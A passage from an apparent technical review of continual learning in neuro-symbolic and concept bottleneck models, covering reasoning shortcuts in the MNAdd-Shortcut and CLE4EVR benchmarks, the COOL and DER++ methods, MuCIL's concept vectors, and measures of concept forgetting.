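Here the change is the sum, over all training examples, of the absolute differences between the previous and current models' concept probabilities. The constant γ is finite and depends on the network architecture, the rules and the data. The average loss must be low if the previous model did well on old tasks, the new model does well on the current one, and the concept probabilities have barely changed.

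The idea behind the bound is that a label's probability can't change by more than the concept probabilities do in total, because it is a weighted sum of them with weights between zero and one. The theorem also requires both models to give every training label a probability above zero, because otherwise the loss would be infinite.

COOL penalises the KL divergence instead of the absolute differences, but a low KL divergence guarantees small differences because, by Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total difference is at most twice the KL divergence. For the 4 in the example, the total difference is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and its square, 3.24, is below 2 × 2.65 = 5.3.

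Under this bound, stable concepts keep the old labels right, but the labels can also stay right when the concepts change, as the example shows. The bound holds even for a model whose concepts are stable but wrong, so COOL needs the annotated examples as well as the buffer. The theorem counts changes on every old example, while COOL can only penalise changes on those in its buffer, which holds 1,000 examples in MNAdd-Shortcut.

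### Labels and concepts rank the methods in opposite order

The table shows the results for DeepProbLog in per cent. "Annotated" is the share of training examples with true digits.

| Method | Annotated | Labels | Concepts | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 10% | 82.1 | 49.4 | 5.0 |
| COOL | 10% | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| COOL | 0% | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |

With 10% of examples annotated, DER++ is 11 points ahead of COOL on labels and 31 points behind on concepts. On unseen combinations of digits, DER++ gets about one sum in twenty right, while COOL gets more than half.

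DER++'s replay did not improve concept accuracy, since plain fine-tuning, which has no buffer, ends with the same accuracy. Replay did help the model keep giving the right sums of even digits that it no longer read correctly.

DER++'s concept accuracy of 49.4% suggests that it reads the odd digits correctly and the even ones wrongly. Marconato and colleagues' confusion matrices, which show how often a model reads one digit as another, support this interpretation but cover only a single run. According to the accompanying description, ER, DER and DER++ are very likely to end in the shortcut that reads 4 as 9, while COOL keeps the correct readings. In that shortcut, every even digit is wrong and the odd ones can all be right, which gives an accuracy of about 50%.

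The average by itself could also come from a model that reads half of the digits correctly in each task, but the label accuracy makes that unlikely. An average label accuracy of 82.1% over two tasks means at least 64% on each. Task 2 has no shortcuts, so a model that gets most of its sums right must also read most odd digits correctly. That means the model reads few even digits correctly, even though it gets most of their sums right.

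The 36 unseen pairs of digits, ignoring order, provide another check. Of these, 25 have one odd and one even digit, and 11 have two even digits. A model that has learned any of the five shortcuts gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right, because only these pairs have one digit from each group and errors that cancel. If all 36 pairs are equally common in the test, such a model should score 2/36, or 5.6%, and DER++ scored 5.0%.

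COOL's label accuracy may be lower because it has to distinguish 4s from 9s, while a model that has learned the shortcut can treat them alike and still get the training sums right. COOL's concepts are also far from perfect, but its average concept accuracy of 80.2% over two tasks means that it reads at least 60% of the even digits correctly.

Without annotated examples, COOL fails on all three measures. Its average concept accuracy of 24.1% means it gets fewer than half of the digits right in either task, so even the odd digits are affected. A likely cause is that the model learns a wrong reading in task 1, which concept replay then trains it to keep. Marconato and colleagues accept this limitation and note that remembering poor-quality concepts has little benefit.

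Tuning may also have affected the comparison. Each method used the learning rate and other settings that gave the best label accuracy on validation data from both tasks. In a benchmark with shortcuts, this can favour settings that produce wrong concepts. Tuning on concepts might have raised COOL's concept score, but it would have required more annotated data.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about when DER++ lost the even digits, because final concept accuracy reflects only the state after task 2. The model probably read the even digits correctly after task 1 and then forgot them, since a tenth of the examples were labeled with their true digits, but confirming this would require measuring concept accuracy between the two tasks.

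### Counting the shortcuts

In later work, the same group asked how many shortcuts a given problem has. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, count the readings that fit every training label:

number of perfect readings = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

Here g is a true combination of concepts, α is a possible way of reading it, and β applies the rules to get the label. The bracket equals 1 if α gives the right label for every training example and 0 otherwise. The total always includes the correct reading, so the number of shortcuts is the total minus one. The formula assumes that each image has definite concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the network reads the same concepts in the same way every time.

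There are 10⁵ = 100,000 ways to assign a reading to each of the five even digits in MNAdd-Shortcut, but only six are consistent with the four sums.

The count of six perfect readings depends on the network reading each image separately. If it sees both images at once, it can assign each training combination any pair of digits with the right sum. Seven ordered pairs of digits add up to 6, nine to 10 and seven to 12. Two of the training combinations sum to 10, so there are 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969 perfect readings.

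A network that sees both images doesn't even need to recognise digits. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the task has only the sums 2 and 3, so the network can always report 2 for the left digit and either 0 or 1 for the right one, depending on the sum. MNAdd-Seq has a task with exactly these sums, so it too is free of shortcuts only if the network reads the images separately.

Reading concepts separately is one form of *disentanglement*, which means that each predicted concept depends only on the corresponding true concept. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested its effect on ordinary digit addition, with all 100 combinations of digits in the training data. They trained models until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and checked how many had learned a shortcut. Without disentanglement, the share with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic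 Loss (which uses the rules only as a penalty) and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. With disentanglement, it was zero for all three.

This experiment shows that complete data are not enough to prevent shortcuts. Another example from the same work shows why. A model receives three bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Four of the eight combinations have label 1 and four have label 0. An unrestricted model can read each combination as any of the four that share its label, so 4⁸ = 65,536 readings predict every label correctly. If the model has to read each bit separately and by the same rule, only the correct reading is left, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three bits always changes the label.

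If the model is allowed to be uncertain, two readings that fit the labels perfectly give infinitely many solutions, because any mixture of the two also fits them perfectly. DeepProbLog can't express most of these mixtures because of its independence assumption, as in the example of the 4 and the 6 above.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) replaces the count with a yes-or-no test of whether exactly one mapping from true concepts to predicted ones satisfies the constraints set by the training labels. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in these constraints. In MNAdd-Shortcut, a model can raise its readings of 0, 2 and 4 while lowering those of 6 and 8, and still satisfy the constraints. Because this analysis needs only the rules and the combinations in the training data, a designer could find the problem before training a model.

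### What removes a shortcut

The formula also shows what a remedy can change. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues name four factors: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training loss and the network's architecture. MNAdd-Shortcut is small enough that we can work out how several remedies would affect the six perfect readings of its even digits.

| Addition to task 1 | New condition | Readings left |
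|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 |
| The pair 8 + 8 = 16 | 2 · (2 + s) = 16 | 1 |
| The product of 0 and 6 as a second label | (6 − s) · s = 0 | 1 |
| True digit for the 4s | 10 − s = 4 | 1 |
| Redrawing each image from its reading | No two digits share a reading | 2 |

In principle, annotating a single kind of digit is therefore enough. If the network reads a 4 as 4, the sums determine how it must read the other digits. Marconato and colleagues likewise note that annotating only some of the concepts is often sufficient.

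The last remedy trains the model to reconstruct its input from the predicted concepts. In rows 2 to 5 of the table of readings, at least two digits share a reading, so the reading doesn't determine which digit to draw. The shortcut that reads 4 as 9 gives all five even digits different readings, so reconstruction doesn't rule it out. It would cause a problem only once task 2 arrives, because 0 and 5 would then both be read as 5.

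Reconstruction can also fail to rule out wrong readings because the model needs extra variables to describe the handwriting. The theory assumes that these variables contain no information about which digit it is. If they do, the model can redraw the image correctly whatever reading it gives. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports a model that reconstructed its input but had still learned a shortcut.

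Experiments on a similar problem show that remedies can be much weaker in practice than in theory. MNIST-EvenOdd is a single-task version of digit addition that uses 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the models read the two digits separately.

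| Remedy | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| Entropy penalty | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Concept supervision | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Entropy penalty and concept supervision | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 |

The entropy penalty encourages the model to use all ten digits about equally often. By itself, it raised the label score to 98.1 but left the concept score at almost zero. The concept score is lower than DER++'s in MNAdd-Shortcut because this dataset allows the odd digits to change meaning too.

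Concept supervision by itself had no effect on DeepProbLog either. The annotations that helped COOL in MNAdd-Shortcut may therefore not be enough in other problems. The best combination also depended on the type of model. Semantic Loss never got above 61.5 on concepts, probably because it uses a separate neural layer to predict the label.

Predicting two labels at once worked better. In a small test with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on concepts when it learned only the sum, 37.6 when it learned only the product, and 99.8 when it learned both. This remedy needs no concept annotations, but it requires a second useful label that depends on the same concepts, and many applications don't have one.

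The designer of a task sequence could remove a shortcut by having a later task reuse old concepts in a new way, for example by adding an even digit to an odd one. Task 2 of MNAdd-Shortcut contains no even digits, so it provides no evidence about how to read them.

### Shortcuts outside digit addition

A car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that reports every pedestrian as a red light will obey this rule perfectly. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues use this example to show what happens when the rule changes. If the same concepts later guide an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when there is a pedestrian in the road.

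They also measured shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes. The model predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts and uses them to derive which of four actions are possible, such as moving forward or turning left. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts without concept supervision, and 68.2 and 60.5 with it. As with COOL and DER++, the model with better concepts has a somewhat lower label score.

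The annotations used for supervision also contained errors. For many images, the dataset marks the concepts needed for a left turn as absent even though a left turn is possible. Models trained on these annotations learned to predict the concepts as absent.

Wrong concepts also undermine formal verification. An engineer might want to prove that a car always stops when it detects a pedestrian. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that such checks are unreliable if the concept "pedestrian" doesn't correspond to actual pedestrians. They review many remedies and conclude that finding an effective one that doesn't require extensive annotation is still an open problem.

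*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) builds disentanglement into the model by using a separate prototype extractor for each concept. Prototypes are reference points that the model compares with each input. However, reading each concept separately doesn't remove every shortcut if the training data lack the right combinations, as the six readings in MNAdd-Shortcut show.

So far, the rules have been fixed and correct. A CBM has to learn its top layer, which gives it another way to fit the labels with wrong concepts. If it reads every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, it can learn an addition table with the same two digits swapped and still get every sum right. This works for any of the 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of the ten digits. Even training on all 100 digit pairs doesn't rule out any of these readings, although it would leave only the correct one if the addition rule were fixed and the network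 read each image separately.

CBMs normally train on annotated concepts, which limits this freedom, but the problem returns when annotations are scarce. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models with a learned top layer and derives conditions under which they learn the right concepts. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

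## Comparing coloured shapes over five tasks

CLE4EVR, the third benchmark from Marconato and colleagues, replaces addition with comparison. Each image shows two simple computer-rendered objects in the style of CLEVR scenes, and the label indicates whether they share their colour, their shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes, for ten of each in total. Both objects in a training image come from the same task. The labelling rule stays the same throughout. Methods with a replay buffer can keep 250 old examples.

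A detector first locates the two objects, and a network then predicts the colour and shape of each. DeepProbLog applies the comparison rule to these predictions. If p₁(c) and p₂(c) are the probabilities that the first and second object have colour c, then

P(same colour) = Σ_c p₁(c) · p₂(c)

The same formula gives the probability of a shared shape. The model treats concepts as independent, so it multiplies the colour and shape probabilities to get the probability of each of the four labels. If a shared colour and a shared shape each have probability 0.9, "both" gets 0.81, "same colour only" and "same shape only" get 0.09 each, and "neither" gets 0.01.

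The names of the colours play no part in this formula. It only matters whether the two objects get the same name.

### Four colours with two names

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with four colours. Task 1 has red and grey objects, and task 2 has green and blue ones. A model could learn red and grey correctly, then classify green objects as red and blue ones as grey.

This model gets every training pair right. It reads two green objects as two red ones, and a green and a blue object as red and grey, so it still answers correctly whether the colours match. Its readings of red and grey haven't changed, so it also passes any test on task 1. It makes errors only when an image mixes colours from the two tasks.

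| True colours | Read as | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | Red and red | Same | No |
| Red and blue | Red and grey | Different | Yes |
| Grey and green | Grey and red | Different | Yes |
| Grey and blue | Grey and grey | Same | No |

The model misjudges half of the mixed pairs, although its label accuracy on both tasks is perfect.

The full benchmark allows far more such errors. Within one task, the labels only require the two colours to have different names. With ten names available, 10 × 9 = 90 ways of naming them fit the labels. Nothing links the tasks, so 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, ways of naming the ten colours fit the whole sequence, and only one is correct. The shapes have just as many. Training on all five tasks at once wouldn't reduce the number, because no training image shows colours from different tasks together, such as red and green.

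Images that pair colours from different tasks would help only partly. If the training data included all 40 such pairs, the model would have to give all ten colours different names, which leaves 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the names. The model could still call every red object blue and every blue object red and judge every comparison correctly, because the rule only requires it to tell the colours apart.

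Digit addition requires fewer concept annotations than CLE4EVR. In MNAdd-Shortcut, annotating only the 4s is in principle enough to fix the readings of all five even digits, because the sums link them. In CLE4EVR, each colour and each shape needs its own annotations. From annotated red objects, for example, the model learns only that grey isn't red, and nothing about green.

### Nearly equal labels, very different concepts

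The table shows final results in per cent when 1% of the training examples have annotated concepts, which is about 12 images per task.

| Method | Labels | Concepts | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

COOL and DER++ are 0.2 points apart in label accuracy, but COOL gets about four times as many concepts right. Label accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either method. In MNAdd-Shortcut, by contrast, COOL's better concepts came with a label accuracy 11 points below that of DER++.

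DER++'s concept accuracy is close to 20%. A model would get this score if it named the colours and shapes of the last task perfectly and got those of the other four wrong, because each task contributes a fifth of the average.

Its score on unseen combinations fits the same explanation. Suppose the model classifies every colour in the benchmark as one of the last task's two colours. To get the labels right within each task, it has to give that task's two colours different names. Half of the mixed pairs will then seem to share a colour, as in the four-colour example. If the shapes behave in the same way, half will seem to share a shape. The right answer in this test is always "neither", which the model will give for only a quarter of the mixed images. DER++ scored a little above that, at 32.4%. Random guessing among four answers would also give 25%, but it couldn't reach 83% on the ordinary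 labels.

With no annotations, experience replay (ER) had the highest label accuracy of the three, at 85.3%, but its concept accuracy was only 10.2%, about the 10% expected if names were assigned arbitrarily. This failure differs from the one in DER++. Without annotations, ER could not learn which of its outputs was supposed to mean "red", so its low concept accuracy is not evidence of forgetting.

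Just 12 annotated images per task are enough for COOL. They contain 24 objects, so each colour and each shape has about 12 annotated examples. Training on the labels of the other images already teaches the network to distinguish the task's two colours, so the annotations are mostly needed to show which colour is which.

### How later tasks overwrite annotated concepts

DER++ had the same annotations as COOL in every task, so it should have been able to learn the names. As with the even digits in MNAdd-Shortcut, final accuracy can't show whether it learned them and then lost them. Marconato and colleagues measured this for CLE4EVR with confusion matrices for the concepts after each task. They used DER with 10% of the examples annotated, or about 120 images per task.

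The matrices show that DER learns the new colours and shapes of a task but misclassifies them after later tasks. This is concept forgetting in the strict sense, because the model first learned the concepts correctly and then lost them. It occurred even with ten times as many annotations as in the table above.

During task 5, each annotated object has one of the two newest colours. The concept loss raises the score of the correct colour and lowers the scores of the other nine, eight of which belong to earlier tasks. No annotated red objects remain in the training data to raise the score for "red" again. The network therefore learns to favour the newest colour names and will tend to apply them to old objects too. The top layer of a CBM favours the newest sums in MNAdd-Seq for a similar reason.

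This reverses the four-colour example, where the model had no annotations in task 2 and labelled the new colours as old ones. With annotations in every task, the model names the new colours correctly but is likely to mislabel the old ones. It may label red as green and grey as blue, which again collapses four colours into two names.

Replay doesn't stop this, for the same reason as in MNAdd-Shortcut. If the model starts to classify the red and grey objects in a buffered image as green and blue, its answer stays the same, so training on the label or the stored label scores doesn't correct the mistake.

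Replay helps the model keep the two objects' colours distinct, but doesn't stop it from changing which colours it assigns to them. If the model starts to classify *both* objects as green, it will wrongly predict that they share a colour, and training on the buffered image will push the two classifications apart again. Training on that image doesn't favour red and grey over green and blue, however, because both pairs give the correct answer.

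COOL stores the concept probabilities, so the same change from red to green produces a large penalty. It might also work to simply keep the annotated images with their annotations and continue training on them. There are only 60 across the five tasks, 12 per task, so they would fit in a buffer of 250. ER, DER and DER++ in their standard forms store no concept annotations, so we can't tell from their results how much of COOL's advantage comes from storing probabilities and how much would come from any method that keeps training the model on the old concepts.

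### Weak points in the experiment

Every image in the test of unseen combinations has the same correct answer, "neither", so a model that always answered "neither" would score 100%. COOL doesn't do this, since it also gets 83.2% of the ordinary labels right, and those include objects that match. But the test can only detect one type of error, reporting a match that isn't there.

A model with the wrong name for every colour and shape could also score 100%, as long as all the names were different. The test therefore measures whether a model distinguishes old concepts from new ones, and concept accuracy measures whether it names them correctly. COOL can score higher on unseen combinations than on concepts partly because misreading a colour only makes the answer wrong if the wrong name is the other object's colour. A fairer test would include images whose objects do match, such as a red object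 in a shape from task 1 beside a red object in a shape from task 4.

Marconato and colleagues trained the detector on task 1 and then froze it, so the experiment can't show whether a model forgets how to find objects. If the detector misses an object, the image counts as wrong regardless of the method, which limits the accuracy any method can reach. The detector may well miss more objects in later tasks, whose shapes it never trained on. The three label accuracies of 83.0%, 83.2% and 85.3% could be so close partly because all three methods are near that limit.

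COOL's own scores are weak evidence of something similar. Each answer depends on four readings, two colours and two shapes. If the model got 85.9% of these right and the errors were independent, all four would be right in 0.859⁴, or 54%, of the images, but COOL's label accuracy is 83.2%. Either its errors tend to occur together in the same images, as they would if the detector had missed an object, or many of them leave the answer unchanged, and probably both are true. The main comparison still holds, because a detector shared by both methods can't explain a gap of 65 points in concept accuracy.

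Marconato and colleagues chose each method's training settings by label accuracy, as they did for MNAdd-Shortcut. Other settings might have given DER++ somewhat better concepts, but they probably would not have closed the gap, which comes from what the method stores.

The biggest limitation is probably the design of the sequence. After its task ends, each colour appears only in the buffered images. In real data, red objects would keep appearing, sometimes next to green ones. Those images would help the model keep distinguishing the two colours, and new annotations would reinforce their names. The scenes are also synthetic, with a fixed list of colours and shapes and none of the ambiguous cases that make annotations of real photographs noisy. CLE4EVR is good evidence that a model can forget annotated concepts while its label predictions remain stable, but much weaker evidence of how often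 this would happen in practice.

### Later uses of the benchmark

Other work has used CLE4EVR mainly to study reasoning shortcuts without a sequence of tasks. *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which shares some authors with the original work, introduced rsbench, a collection that turns CLE4EVR into a configurable image generator and changes its default rule. The suite's documentation describes the same basic problem as the four-colour example, in which colours and shapes can collapse into each other when some combinations never appear. The paper's main experiments use three other problems, so they report no new CLE4EVR scores.

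The closest comparison comes from Bortolotti and colleagues, who trained models on a related variant of CLEVR, with all the data available at once. Each image contains two to four objects, and a logical formula sorts the images into three classes. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, reached an F1 score of 0.99 on labels but only 0.25 on concepts.

That low score is more damaging than ER's 10.2% in CLE4EVR, because Bortolotti and colleagues matched the predicted concepts to the true ones as favourably as possible before scoring. A model that had only swapped red and grey would have lost nothing, so this one was mixing concepts up. Its score for concept collapse, which rises when a model merges concepts that should be distinct, was 0.57, compared with 0.01 on ordinary digit addition. A CBM without concept supervision had the same label score, and scored 0.19 on concepts and 0.35 on collapse.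 As in MNAdd-Shortcut, concepts can go wrong even when a model is not trained on a sequence of tasks.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tried several remedies, but only contrastive learning brought a clear improvement. It trains a model to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. This reduced collapse but did not make the concepts more accurate. In CLE4EVR, it might likewise help a model separate red from green without teaching it which is which.

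*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* examines the rsbench version without training a model. A program searched for assignments of concepts that satisfy the rule and stopped at its limit of 10,000 wrong ones. Restricted to one-to-one assignments, it found 5,759. The paper then tested how many true concepts must be revealed to leave only the correct assignment. Revealing them in random order succeeded in 80% of runs and took 7.1 of the eight concepts on average. A greedy procedure, which repeatedly picked a remaining wrong assignment and revealed a concept that ruled it out, never succeeded. The analysis used only a handful of made-up examples, and more data could rule out some wrong assignments. Still, having to reveal nearly every concept fits the conclusion that this type of rule gives little information about names.

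*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) reveals a further weakness in the count of 5,759. The eight concepts are the colour, shape, material and size of two objects. By default, these attributes have two, three, two and three possible values, respectively. Matching eight concepts one-to-one with eight values has no natural meaning here, because a colour can't take the value "large".

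Xu raises a related objection to how *Constraint-Based Analysis* defines symmetry. A symmetry is a relabelling of values, such as swapping red and grey everywhere, that turns every reading that fits the rule into another one that fits. The definition applies the same relabelling to all concepts, so they must share a set of values. One way to give CLE4EVR's concepts a shared set is to pad the shorter lists of values with dummies. Symmetries then seem to leave 90.91% of pairs of fitting readings unexplained, and which pairs these are depends on the order of the attributes in a configuration file. When Xu allows each concept its own relabelling, symmetries account for every pair.

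Xu also trained 20 models on the rsbench rule, using synthetic inputs instead of images. The models made 20,223 concept errors that left the label correct, and a symmetry of the rule explains every one. This follows from the mathematics, so it mostly confirms that the calculations are sound. The number of errors, about 1,000 per model, is more informative because a rule can allow concept errors that training never produces.

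*Constraint-Based Analysis* cites the original work as showing that reasoning shortcuts persist in continual learning and require concept replay. However, none of these four later works trains a model on a sequence of CLE4EVR tasks, so they don't replicate the gap between DER++ and COOL. The evidence that later tasks overwrite annotated colours and shapes still comes from the group that designed both the benchmark and COOL.

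## Recognising birds and objects from a growing list of attributes

Research on forgetting in CBMs began with photographs of birds, a year before MNAdd-Seq and CLE4EVR. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues studied how training on annotated attributes affects forgetting in the layer that represents the concepts in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They introduced two measures of how much information about learned concepts a model loses as new tasks arrive. They also found that attribute supervision led to more stable saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect a prediction.

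In that study, the model had the complete list of attributes from the first task onward, including any that only later species would need. This assumption is reasonable for birds, because a fixed list of colours and shapes can describe species that appear only in later tasks. It is harder to justify for a model that learns to recognise cats first and golden retrievers later, because a list written only for cats could include "four legs", which both animals share, but would not include "golden fur".

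*Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) studies this second situation, in which new classes reuse old concepts and add their own. According to the paper, earlier work assumed either one fixed list of concepts or, as in *ICICLE* (Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023), separate concepts for each task.

Agrawal and colleagues used three datasets, each split into five or ten tasks. ImageNet-100 has photographs of 100 kinds of animals and objects, and CIFAR-100 has small images of 100 classes. A language model wrote the concept lists for both. With five tasks, the ImageNet-100 list grows from 214 concepts to 641. The paper's counts imply that the classes in the last task use 96 new concepts and 87 that were already on the list. The CIFAR-100 list grows from 257 to 925.

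The third dataset is CUB, with all 312 of its attributes instead of the 112 that Koh and colleagues kept. Every task uses the same 312, so the list doesn't grow. The bird experiments therefore repeat the 2022 setting, and only the experiments on the other two datasets test what happens when new concepts arrive.

### One vector for each concept

Agrawal and colleagues' model, MuCIL, starts with two pretrained networks. One turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one for each small patch. The other turns the name of each concept, such as "floppy ears", into a text vector. Two transformer blocks then process all these vectors together, letting each vector draw on the others. The vector for "floppy ears" can therefore take in information from the patches that show the ears. The output contains one vector per concept, each based on both the concept's name and the image.

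A transformer accepts sequences of any length, so MuCIL can add a concept by making the sequence longer, without new weights. A CBM needs a new unit and new weights in the top layer for each new concept. MuCIL requires extra computation, however, because it processes every image together with the whole list of concepts. A version with a transformer that needs less computation had almost the same label accuracy.

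Training combines three losses:

label loss + λ₁ · concept loss + λ₂ · grounding loss

The grounding loss ties each concept vector to the text. For n concepts it is

−(1/n) · Σ_k cos(t_k, W · c_k + b)

Here t_k is the text vector of concept k, c_k is the concept vector that the transformer produces, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. All concepts share W and b, so the loss is lowest when one linear map can recover every concept's name from its concept vector.

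Agrawal and colleagues argue that this gives each vector a definite meaning, but that seems too strong. The transformer receives the text vector as part of its input, so it could achieve a low loss by passing the text through unchanged, whatever the photograph shows. The vector for "floppy ears" could then encode the name without encoding whether the animal has them.

The concept loss has to supply that information. A single small layer, shared by all concepts, turns each concept vector into a probability that the concept is present. Agrawal and colleagues call these outputs *concept neurons*. Most concepts are absent from any given image, so the loss gives more weight to those present. If a bird has 30 of the 312 attributes, each present attribute has weight 282/312, or 0.90, and each absent one has weight 30/312, or 0.10. The two groups then have equal total weight, so a model can't do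 well by predicting "absent" everywhere.

### A label that bypasses the concept neurons

A CBM would now compute the label from the concept neurons. MuCIL computes it from the concept vectors instead. If y is the text vector of a class name, the score of that class is

c₁ · y + c₂ · y + … + c_n · y

The model chooses the class with the highest score. This classifier has no weights of its own, so it can't forget the way a CBM's top layer forgets addition in MNAdd-Seq.

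However, the concept neurons don't appear in the formula. The score also equals (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n) · y, so the label depends only on the sum of the concept vectors. Information can move from one concept's vector to another's without affecting the label.

Suppose there are two concepts, "whiskers" and "floppy ears", and each concept's vector has a part that encodes its name and two numbers that depend on the image. For a photograph of a cat, these numbers are (2, 0) for whiskers and (0, 1) for floppy ears, which sum to (2, 1). If the class vector is (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, cat scores 2 and dog scores 1, so the model predicts cat. If the concept neurons subtract 1 from the first number for each concept and convert the result to a probability, they give whiskers a probability of 0.73 and floppy ears 0.27.

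Suppose later training swaps the two pairs of numbers. The sum is still (2, 1), and cat still has the higher score, 2 to 1, but the concept neurons now indicate floppy ears and no whiskers. The grounding loss would penalise a swap of whole vectors, but it has no effect on parts of a vector that W does not use.

MuCIL is therefore not a CBM by the definition used here. Its concept neurons describe the image alongside the label, and correcting one by hand does not change the label. To test corrections, Agrawal and colleagues had to train a separate linear classifier on the concept neurons. In one of their examples, this classifier mistook a jay for a hammerhead shark, and raising the scores for concepts such as "beak" and "tail and feathers" fixed the error. They give only selected examples, so it isn't clear how often this works. They leave a correction method that needs no extra classifier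 to future work.

### How much label accuracy survives

The table compares the label accuracy, in per cent, of MuCIL and a CBM whose concepts and top layer are trained jointly. The first figure is for training on all the data at once, and the second is for training on five tasks in sequence, using ER with a buffer of 500 images.

| Dataset | CBM, all at once | CBM, five tasks | MuCIL, all at once | MuCIL, five tasks |
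|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.7 | 23 | 85.7 | 67 |
| CUB | 72.3 | 38 | 84.0 | 78 |
| ImageNet-100 | 77.7 | 30 | 84.7 | 80 |

MuCIL loses about 6 points on CUB, compared with about 34 for the CBM. This difference could come from how MuCIL handles concepts, but also from its pretrained networks, which strongly affect its results. Its final accuracy on CUB ranged from 55.3% to 82.2% across the nine pairs of image and text networks that Agrawal and colleagues tried. The CBM may also be a weak example of its kind, since Koh and colleagues' best CBM classified about 80% of birds correctly when trained on all species together.

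MuCIL also needs replay that trains directly on old labels. MuCIL reached 30% on the birds after five tasks and 15% after ten when combined with A-GEM, which uses stored examples only to prevent training steps that would raise the loss on them. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether a method without stored images could preserve the links between concepts and classes. Javadi and colleagues and *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) have since studied the setting without stored images.

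### Three measures for concepts

Label accuracy can't show what happened to MuCIL's concept neurons, so Agrawal and colleagues introduced three further measures.

*Concept linear accuracy* measures how well the concept neurons distinguish the classes. After the model has trained on t tasks, the experimenter freezes it, computes the concept scores for a set of images, and trains a new linear classifier (a linear probe) to predict the class from those scores alone. The concept linear accuracy is the accuracy of this probe. Agrawal and colleagues write it as LA(t, Y, C), where Y is the set of classes and C is the set of concepts.

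*Concept-class relationship forgetting* measures how far concept linear accuracy falls over time. For each task k, it uses the classes that were new in that task and all the concepts known by then. With T tasks in total, the formula is

(1/(T − 1)) · Σ_{t=2}^{T} (1/(t − 1)) · Σ_{k=1}^{t−1} [LA(k, Y_k, C_k) − LA(t, Y_k, C_k)]

The term in brackets is the drop for task k between the time the model learned it and a later task t. The inner sum averages these drops over all earlier tasks, and the outer sum averages the result over the whole sequence.

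In an invented example with three tasks, concept linear accuracy for the classes of task 1 is 0.90 after task 1, 0.84 after task 2 and 0.78 after task 3. For the classes of task 2, it is 0.88 after task 2 and 0.80 after task 3. The drop at t = 2 is 0.06. At t = 3, the two drops are 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.10. Relationship forgetting is the mean of 0.06 and 0.10, or 0.08. A negative result would mean that later tasks had improved the old concepts.

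The table shows the measured values after five tasks with 2,000 stored images. The middle row is for a jointly trained CBM that has all the concepts from the start, as in the 2022 study.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, growing list | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| CBM, full list from the start | 0.094 | 0.036 | 0.163 |
| MuCIL | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

On ImageNet-100, concept accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points in the ordinary CBM and 1.7 points in MuCIL. Over ten tasks, the drop kept growing in the CBM but stayed level in MuCIL.

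Having every concept in advance didn't help the CBM. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that concepts for future classes first acquire a false meaning, which later training has to change. For instance, no image in the first task may be labelled "scaly skin", so the model learns to use features unrelated to skin to predict that the concept is absent. The explanation is plausible, but the two CBMs differ by less than two points on ImageNet-100 and by about a tenth of a point on CIFAR-100. On CUB they are the same model, because the list of concepts never grows.

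The name "relationship forgetting" is somewhat misleading, because it measures how much information about the classes disappears from the concept predictions. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model that may still predict concepts correctly but has forgotten how they relate to classes. The measure does not test for this, because the experimenter trains a new classifier for every measurement instead of using the link the model has learned. If a CBM kept all its concepts intact but its top layer forgot every old class, its relationship forgetting would be zero. The CBM that still recognised most digits in MNAdd-Seq but could no longer add them would probably score well too.

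This helps explain why the CBM's label accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by an average of 40 points with the same buffer, while relationship forgetting was only 14.5. Part of the gap arises because the new classifier is tested only on distinguishing the classes within a single task. The rest probably comes from the CBM's top layer.

The third measure, *active concept ratio*, shows which tasks the active concepts come from. On the images of task j, the model marks some of the concepts known by task i as present, and the ratio is the share of these that were new in task i. If 50 of 200 such concepts were new in task i, the ratio is 0.25.

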